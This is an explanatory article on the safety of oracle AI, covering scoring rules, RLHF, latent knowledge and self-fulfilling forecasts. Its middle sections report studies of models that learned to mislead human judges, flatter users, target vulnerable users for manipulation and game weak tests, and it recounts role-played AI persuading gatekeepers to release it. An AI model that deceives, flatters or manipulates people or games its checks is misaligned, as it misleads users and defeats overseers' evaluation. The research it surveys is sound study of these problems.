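# The safety of AI systems that only predict or only answer questions

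## Predictors, question-answerers, oracles and tools

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system meant to affect the world only through its answers. Proponents hope that a very capable system would be much less dangerous if it supplied information and left people to do everything else. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. Computer scientists already used the word for something else, as a commenter complains under Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in a similar encyclopaedia. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that instantly solves some problem, possibly one that no real computer could solve.

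The two main kinds of oracle are predictors and question-answerers. A predictor outputs a probability, a number or a distribution over possible data, and anyone can later score that output against what happens. A question-answerer replies to open questions, usually in free text, and somebody has to judge whether the reply is good.

Suppose a banking regulator is worried about a bank and can consult an AI system. She could ask "What is the probability that it fails this year?" or "What should we do about it?" A system that answers either question is an oracle, because it gives her only information, but the two questions differ a good deal in how safe they are to ask.

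One difference is the number of possible outputs. A probability in whole percentage points has only 101 possible values, so the regulator could decide before asking how she would respond to each. She couldn't do this for a memo of advice. The number of possible 200-word sequences from a vocabulary of 20,000 words has more than 800 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the readable ones are still too many to check in advance, and they include memos with a persuasive false argument or a plan whose harm shows only at the tenth step. Some designs therefore restrict an oracle to a short list of permitted answers.

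The requests also differ in what makes an output correct. Given an agreed definition of failure, the bank will either have failed by 31 December or not. One outcome doesn't make a 20% forecast right or wrong, since events with a 20% chance sometimes happen, but we can check whether the predicted event happens in about a fifth of a few hundred such forecasts. No such outcome settles whether advice was correct. If the regulator follows the memo's advice to merge the bank with a stronger rival and the bank survives, nobody knows whether it would have survived anyway. People who agree on every fact may still disagree on whether the rescue was worth the cost to the rival's shareholders.

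Arithmetic is therefore enough to score the probability once the outcome is known, but a person, or software that imitates a person's judgement, has to score the advice, usually before its consequences are known. Training on the advice scores selects for advice that looks good to the judge. How much this matters depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or search selects answers for a high score.

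None of these distinctions is perfectly sharp. "How many branches did the bank close last year?" is an open question with a checkable answer, while a probability that the bank will fail before 2080 is a prediction that can't be scored until everyone now in office has stopped working.

### Why an honest forecast gets the best score

A forecaster whose pay depends on her score has a reason to report her real opinion only if the scoring rule rewards her for it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability distribution she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse expected score.

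The usual example for yes-or-no questions is the quadratic loss, (y − p)². Here p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower loss is better. Say the forecaster really thinks the bank has a 0.2 chance of failing. If she states 0.2, her expected loss is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)², which comes to 0.16. If she shades the figure down to 0.1 to spare the bank embarrassment, she expects to lose 0.17, and if she exaggerates to 0.3 she expects 0.17 again. In general, writing q for her real estimate, the expected loss is

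(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the q(1 − q) term, which is the uncertainty in the event itself. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Under the absolute loss |y − p|, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting her actual estimate of 0.2, but only 0.20 by reporting zero. Training on that loss would push a system towards reporting probabilities of zero or one even when it is uncertain.

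The Brier score is the average of the quadratic loss over many questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, so 0.25 is a natural score to beat, but it can be too easy. If 5% of banks like this one fail in a year, a forecaster who says 5% every time, without looking at any bank, can expect a score of 0.0475. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares each model with a reference forecast that uses only the base rate, whatever the question is about.

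The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, gives the forecaster a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what occurred. Forecasting sites use both rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

A proper rule only gives the forecaster an incentive to be honest, and an honest but ignorant forecaster can be of no use to the regulator. The derivation also treats q as fixed while p varies. If depositors read the forecast and start withdrawing their money, q changes with p, and the argument for honesty no longer holds as it stands.

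### Where the categories come from

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) is the standard treatment of oracles. Their Oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, summarizes the reasoning. The weak point is the people who read the answers. A very capable system with no physical means of action could still persuade a reader to release it, put a hidden flaw into a useful design, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. The evidence for the risk of persuasion comes from role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the confined AI. He persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three games out of five, although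 each gatekeeper stood to gain $10 by refusing. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence about how people guarding a real system would behave, but they do count against the assumption that a text-only channel is inherently harmless.

The companion paper, however, credits oracles with two advantages. Confinement removes every escape route that needs a factory or a robot arm. An oracle should also be easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each put different values into a "safe" autonomous AI, but they could all agree on an oracle that stays confined and answers accurately. This second argument works well for estimating the probability that a bank fails, but much less well for the regulator's request for advice, because a libertarian and a communist would not agree on which answer is accurate.

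The finer division into kinds of oracle comes from *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which built on an earlier draft by Daniel Dewey. Muehlhauser separated systems that have the goal of answering questions from systems that have no goals. He divided the systems without goals into advisors, which work out what people ought to do, question-answerers, which take any question, and predictors, which produce a probability distribution over future data. He concluded that many of these proposals are either unsafe or "FAI-complete", meaning as hard to build safely as a Friendly AI, a system whose goals fully match human values.

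Advisors fell on the hard side because good advice, as in the bank example, needs some account of what the interests of depositors, taxpayers and shareholders are worth. A question-answerer needs the same account as soon as somebody asks it for advice, so LessWrong treats the difficulty of telling it apart from an advisor as one of the main problems with question-answerers. The probability of a bank failure contains no value judgement, but the taxonomy lists a danger for predictors too, that a powerful enough one might behave as though it had goals, because its forecasts affect the events they are about.

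Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares oracles with genies, sovereigns and tools. Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of the chapter for a reading group, defines each type. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is not built around goals of its own. In the bank example, an oracle would describe a rescue plan, a genie would carry out the plan when told to, and a sovereign would look after the banking system as it saw fit.

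Bostrom thought these types could ultimately achieve much the same things, because each could more or less emulate the others. Someone with a good enough oracle, for example, could ask it for the blueprint of a genie. He treated the types as different approaches to control. Grace suggests that they vary along two scales: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how far people keep a continuing say in what it does. The types do not fit these scales neatly, and other writers divide them differently. Arbital classes oracles as a subtype of genie whose every task is to answer a question.

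Tool AI is a system that computes and displays options or advice and leaves every action to a person, as a route planner does. People have long disputed whether useful tools would stay that way. An agent is a system that chooses outputs for the effects they will have on the world. "Oracle" describes the channel a system acts through, while "agent" describes how it selects its outputs, so a system can be both. An example is a system that sends nothing but text to the regulator and selects the text according to what she will do after reading it. Bostrom allowed for this case, since his oracle could be a mere tool or a rational agent constrained to act only through answers.

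### How a predictor of text becomes an assistant

Most of the systems that now answer open questions began as predictors. Developers start with a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. The network takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats the process across trillions of tokens.

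Pretraining produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Its loss, cross-entropy, is the logarithmic scoring rule under another name, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* lists it among the proper scoring rules. A base model is therefore a predictor in the strict sense. The text it is trained to predict is also already written, so the network's outputs during pretraining cannot change it.

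A base model may not answer a question it is given. It may well continue "What should we do about the bank?" with four more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers train it further to make a chat assistant. They usually begin with written examples of good replies, which the network learns to predict just as it learned to predict other text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces whole replies and is adjusted according to the score each one receives. Commonly, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and training pushes the assistant towards replies that the second model rates highly. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the human preference.

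Training uses nearly the same machinery at each stage but scores outputs differently. In the first stage, an output scores well if it gives a high probability to the text that came next, and by the last stage it scores well if a human or automatic judge approves of it.

### The systems of 2025 and 2026

Forecasting systems fit the definition of a predictor most closely, and general-purpose ones now perform at roughly the level of skilled humans. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that returns probabilities for questions on politics, economics and technology, and claims results indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The developers made that assessment themselves, but open competitions have since produced similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports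 that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a separate Metaculus comparison ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

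Scientific predictors, such as weather models and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, are older and narrower. AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and outputs its three-dimensional shape, which researchers can check by measuring the real protein in a laboratory. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are question-answerers when they only reply. The same models become agents, or parts of agents, when developers let them run programs, edit files and send messages to carry out a task.

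That last overlap is normal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and, here, takes it through a long research process. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that the London company Mantic, whose system finished ahead of every human in the Metaculus Cup, specialises other laboratories' models for forecasting. Such a system began as a predictor of text, became an assistant, and now predicts events.

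How a forecast is used depends on the answer channel, the route by which an output reaches people or other software. Mantic gave one candidate in Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance when the consensus was near 30%. A newspaper could print that figure. With no change to the forecasting model, a trader who believed the figure could pay about 30 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the candidate won, and expect to gain about 10 cents. The company FutureSearch makes such trades on the prediction market Kalshi whenever its AI's estimate differs from the market's, and Hindustan Times reports a gain of 6% since June on an initial $100,000.

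"Predictor" and "question-answerer" therefore describe how people have trained and used a system at least as much as they describe the system itself. The form of the output alone is a poor guide to which term applies. If the regulator asks an ordinary chat assistant for the probability and it answers "about 20%", she can score that number in December. But she does not yet know whether the assistant's training ever rewarded such numbers for matching what happened, or only for sounding reasonable to the person who asked.

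## Answers trained on human approval

For most open questions, an assistant's developers have no outcome to check an answer against, so they score it by somebody's opinion of it. Answers usually score well because they are right, but some wrong answers score well too, and the more strongly training optimizes for high scores, the more of these wrong answers it is likely to find.

### How a rater's choice becomes a model's habit

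In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores in an assistant's last stage of training come from people's preferences. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, some for whether an answer is correct and others for whether users like it, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The score can diverge from the truth at every step. The model copies any mistakes that writers missed in the examples it learns to imitate. The people who then compare replies often have little time and no expert knowledge of the subject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that such raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed replies that are assertive, long or flattering.

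The second model, which learns to predict these choices, is the reward model. The usual formula takes the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r is the reward model's score for each reply. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If raters tend to favour replies that agree with them, then agreement raises r. As the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains, the assistant can then collect reward by agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.

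When developers train the assistant towards replies with a high score r, they usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each reply with a probability proportional to its probability under the original model times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

A small bias can grow a lot at this point. Suppose the regulator asks whether her decision to keep the bank open was sound, and the untrained assistant gives a frank reply and a flattering one equally often. Raters choose the flattering reply 60% of the time, so its r is higher by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained assistant flatters her 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, which means much more optimisation pressure, the odds of flattery rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it flatters her 98% of the time.

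The same arithmetic favours frankness if people choose the frank reply 60% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) studies this amplification formally. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, the paper shows that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data. This training can therefore easily produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but it doesn't have to.

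### Two reporters with the same score

Less biased raters would help, but a problem would remain even if raters made no mistakes during training. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by searching over long sequences of actions. For each sequence, a predictor forecasts what the security camera will show, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecast videos would look fine. Yet to forecast those videos correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to train the system to report such facts when asked.

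An obvious approach is to attach a question-answering part, called a reporter, to the predictor and train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would answer perfectly in those cases. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred into human language. The "human simulator" calculates what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

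The regulator could face the same problem. Suppose she has a system that forecasts banks' future accounts from their payment records, and she wants it to answer the question "Is this bank hiding losses?" An examiner labels 1,000 banks for training by reading their published accounts, all correctly. After training, she asks about a bank that has disguised its losses well enough to fool the examiner.

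| Bank | Truth | Examiner | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 honest banks, in training | No | No | No | No |
| 50 clumsy concealments, in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One skilful concealment, after training | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters score 1,000 out of 1,000, so the training score gives no reason to prefer the translator. They disagree only about the last bank, the one she most needs to know about. If the examiner had made mistakes, and ten of the supposedly honest banks in training had also been skilful concealers, the translator would have scored 990 and the simulator still 1,000, so training would have favoured the simulator.

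*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this kind of training. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the system's own best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that stays optimal under the training score, however conditions shift, will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Both theorems apply to agents and to pure question-answerers, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", which the paper names as an example.

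The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it applies only to training strategies that don't distinguish between systems that perform optimally on the training cases. Real training procedures may well be more likely to produce some of those systems than others. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on and the reporter would only need to put it into words, but they wanted a method that didn't depend on this.

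One proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, compares two worlds that look the same on camera. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, since a person watching would see no difference, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with the hidden facts in an arbitrary way that doesn't reveal where the diamond is.

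*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a different approach on a very small scale. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Training rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, and rewarded it more when the imaginary evaluator was more suggestible. Each training prompt included a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the prompt described an evaluator stricter than any in training, in the hope that the model would extend the pattern. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels. However, in three of the nine training runs the model never lost its original habit of agreeing. The reward also depended partly on the true sums, and nobody could supply the equivalent for the skilfully disguised bank.

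### What training does to the judges

The examiner's problem is hard to study outside an experiment because the researchers have to know the right answers when the judges do not. Wen and colleagues created these conditions for two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

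The reading task used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. A program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

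| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that judges approved | Judges' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became more convincing, but their correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models invented statistics, quoted passages selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set.

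The judges could hardly have read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument, and people with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors. The models were also small and are now old. But carelessness doesn't explain the result, because judges earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540).

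A further comparison suggests that the inaccurate score was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of a score that imitated human approval, the models gave more correct answers, and people mistook the remaining wrong answers for correct ones far less often.

They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, this kind of detector scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. On the models that had picked up the habit from ordinary RLHF, it did little better than guessing. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch a human simulator by looking inside it, although the test covered only one detection method and small models.

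In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, instead of judgments from paid raters. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with the rest, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations would have seen almost nothing wrong. The experiment does not show whether real people would be easier or harder to exploit than simulated ones.

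### Sycophancy in assistants that people use

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

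OpenAI's tests before release also mostly measured approval. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is still a form of approval, but it gives users time to discover that advice was bad.

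More time to judge an answer may not help if the user never connects the advice with the harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied people who discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain the effect, and a satisfied user would be unlikely to notice the omission.

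Most earlier research blamed sycophancy on the stage of training that uses comparisons between replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy of the model from each stage of training. In each family, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinions, and how much its personal advice protected the user's self-image.

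After imitation training alone, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. For personal advice, the large increase usually came during imitation training. Tülu 3, one of the three model families, scored 47.5% as a base model, 74.5% after imitation training and 73.7% after preference training.

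These results are a good reason not to treat preference comparisons as the only source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out human approval as a cause. In all three model families, the replies that won comparisons scored higher on average than the ones that lost on an internal measure of sycophancy. Much of the imitation data came from larger models that had already been through preference training. Developers also choose example replies because they look good to someone, so imitation training depends on someone's approval too, given at an earlier stage. The models had at most eight billion adjustable numbers, so it's unclear whether the largest commercial assistants become sycophantic at the same stage.

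### Scoring answers against facts

Some open questions have checkable answers, and for these developers can replace the judge's opinion with the truth. A base model starts with an advantage because its training loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that accurate probabilities give it the lowest expected loss. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers to which it gave 70% were right about 70% of the time. Its calibration was noticeably worse after the further training that made it an assistant.

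A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts.

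Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages AI assistants from admitting that they don't know. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. Developers who select models for high marks will therefore get models that guess.

The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, which the question states in advance. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability q of being right has an expected value of

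q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and answering pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

A finer version asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a correct answer and then subtract the quadratic loss on the stated confidence. The reward is y − (y − p)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an answer with a true chance q of being correct, the expected reward comes to

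q² − (p − q)².

As with a forecast, the model scores best by stating its real confidence. The q² term also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without that term, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse.

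All of these rewards need a value for y. One is available for arithmetic problems, programs with thorough tests, questions about settled facts, and forecasts once the event has happened. The check has to be a good one, because the model whose programs misled Wen's judges was also scored objectively in training, by whether they passed two easy tests. For factual questions, the reference material limits what the check can establish. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier theoretical framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as something that belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it's true.

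Rewarding a model for correct answers to checkable questions does not necessarily make it honest on other questions. The developers of OLMo 3, one of the model families that Yang and colleagues studied, followed preference training with a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Over that stage, the model's agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a bigger increase than either imitation or preference training had caused. In Tülu 3, agreement rose by only 1.5 points, so the large increase may be peculiar to OLMo 3, but neither result suggests that rewarding verifiable answers stops models from agreeing with users on questions that can't be checked.

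Only part of the regulator's memo of advice can be checked. If the memo says that the stronger rival holds a certain amount of capital, she can look that up, and a training program could base rewards on the accuracy of the claim and its stated confidence. No such check exists for the advice to merge or for the choice of which facts to mention. A memo could consist entirely of true sentences, each with a well-calibrated confidence, and still mislead her by leaving out a fact that mattered.

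Some scoring methods handle questions with no checkable answer by comparing respondents with each other. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies one of them, the Bayesian truth serum, which economists designed for surveys on subjective matters. Each respondent gives an answer and forecasts how everyone else will answer, and an answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents forecast. Under certain assumptions, honesty is the best strategy. But the method doesn't penalize an error that all the respondents share, and copies of one model, or models trained on much the same text, are likely to share many errors.

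The other option is to use a person's verdict in place of y. The scoring rule is still proper, so the system still does best by reporting its real probability, but this is now the probability that the person will approve. If the regulator trained her system on the examiner's verdicts, it could be perfectly calibrated on them and still report 95% confidence that the bank with the skilfully disguised losses was hiding nothing.

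## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast of whether a bank will fail can be scored against the outcome, without anyone having to judge it. But if the regulator publishes a high probability of failure, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is the standard treatment of this problem in machine learning. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the probability of the predicted outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a lender charges more interest to an applicant whom its model rates as risky, and the extra interest makes the applicant more likely to default. Acting on a prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. For example, police who patrol where a model predicts crime may deter it.

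### Two banks and their best-scoring forecasts

Suppose that publishing a failure probability p makes the bank's true probability of failure

f = 0.1 + 0.7p.

The bank then has a 10% chance of failing if the regulator announces zero and an 80% chance if she announces certain failure. The only correct announcement is 1/3, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.7p. This is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after it is announced.

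The quadratic loss is (1 − p)² if the bank fails, which has probability f, and p² if it survives. The expected loss is therefore

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f − 2fp + p².

The honest forecast of 1/3 has an expected loss of 1/3 − 2/9 + 1/9, or 0.222. If the regulator announces zero, f is 0.1 and the other two terms vanish, so the expected loss is 0.1. Substituting for f turns the expected loss into 0.1 + 0.5p − 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0 for probabilities from 0 to 1. The best-scoring forecast is false, because it rules out a failure that has a one-in-ten chance of happening.

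A slightly weaker bank, with 0.2 in place of 0.1, has its fixed point at 2/3.

| Published forecast | First bank: chance of failure | First bank: expected loss | Weaker bank: chance of failure | Weaker bank: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.100 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 33% | 0.222 | 43% | 0.256 |
| 2/3 | 57% | 0.256 | 67% | 0.222 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.200 | 90% | 0.100 |

For the weaker bank, a forecast of certain failure scores best, and making that forecast leads to a 90% chance of failure. An honest forecast would have led to a 67% chance.

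The argument for honesty under a proper scoring rule depends on the uncertainty in the event, q(1 − q), being fixed. Here q is replaced by f, which the forecaster can change. Announcing zero for the first bank loses her 0.01 for misreporting but cuts the uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.09. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain, so they reward a forecaster for making the world more predictable.

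The score doesn't depend on whether a failure would be bad. The false forecast happens to help the first bank and harm the second. If c is the constant in the formula, the expected loss is c for announcing a zero chance of failure and 0.3 − c for announcing certain failure, so the best forecast switches from zero to certain failure as c rises past 0.15. Two almost identical banks on either side of that value would get opposite announcements and end up with chances of failure of about 15% and 85%.

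The logarithmic rule doesn't solve the problem either. Under this rule, the penalty for calling a possible event impossible is unlimited, so the forecaster would not announce zero. But her best forecast for the first bank is still only about 4%, when the true chance is about 13%.

Forecasts that influence the event less are distorted less. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models the true probability as moving some fraction of the way from a base value towards the forecast. The first bank fits this model with a base of 1/3 and a fraction of 0.7. With a base of 30% and a fraction of 0.2, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is about 23%, when the true chance is about 29%. Chan also models the opposite reaction, where a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured. The best forecast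 is then less extreme than the base value. Chan proves that in both models, no strictly proper rule makes the base value the best report, unless the base value is 50% or the event was already certain.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

The regulator might accept only fixed points, but she cannot be sure that one exists. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them false. In 1954 Franco Modigliani and others answered him with fixed-point theorems from topology. If the true probability varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct after it is published.

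Without continuity, there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the cases, which otherwise always occur. Any forecast above one half is therefore wrong because the cases don't occur, and any forecast of one half or less is wrong because they are certain to occur. The best-scoring forecast under the quadratic rule is exactly 50%, even though that forecast makes the cases certain.

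There can also be several fixed points. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe an AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run for a newspaper, whose readers react so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. A rule that selected only for honesty would not determine which one to publish. The expected quadratic loss is 0.09 for both the 10% and the 90% forecast, so the score does not favor the 10% forecast, which leaves the bank fairly safe, over the 90% one.

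The regulator could notice the first failure more easily than the second. If a system announced zero for hundreds of banks like the first one, about a tenth of them would fail, and an ordinary calibration check would expose the error. A system that always chose the 90% fixed point would pass the same check. *Revisiting the Predictability* shows that forecasts which shape outcomes can always be made to satisfy even strict versions of calibration, and that some of them settle at poor equilibria. In its examples, the forecasts match the probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

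### How far a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether some other proper rule would restore honesty. They treat the forecaster as an expert who knows how the world will respond to each possible forecast and chooses the one with the best expected score. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one fixed point exists but a different forecast scores better. If the world's response varies smoothly with the forecast and is drawn at random from a reasonably broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero or one.

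The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. If changing a yes-or-no forecast by one percentage point changes the true probability by at most 0.2 points, the strength is 0.2, and the forecast that scores best under the quadratic rule is at most 10 points from the truth. In general, the error, expressed as a probability, is at most half the strength of the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that errors this large do occur when the strength is 0.5 or less.

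For yes-or-no questions, a well-chosen rule can do much better. For any limit on the forecast's influence and any tolerance for error, there is a proper rule whose best-scoring forecasts are all within that tolerance of the true probability. If the influence is also weak enough to guarantee a single fixed point, a rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to that point.

However, the rule has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. The rule in the proof uses an exponential function, and Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A system trained on it might learn very little about events with even odds. They also prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks.

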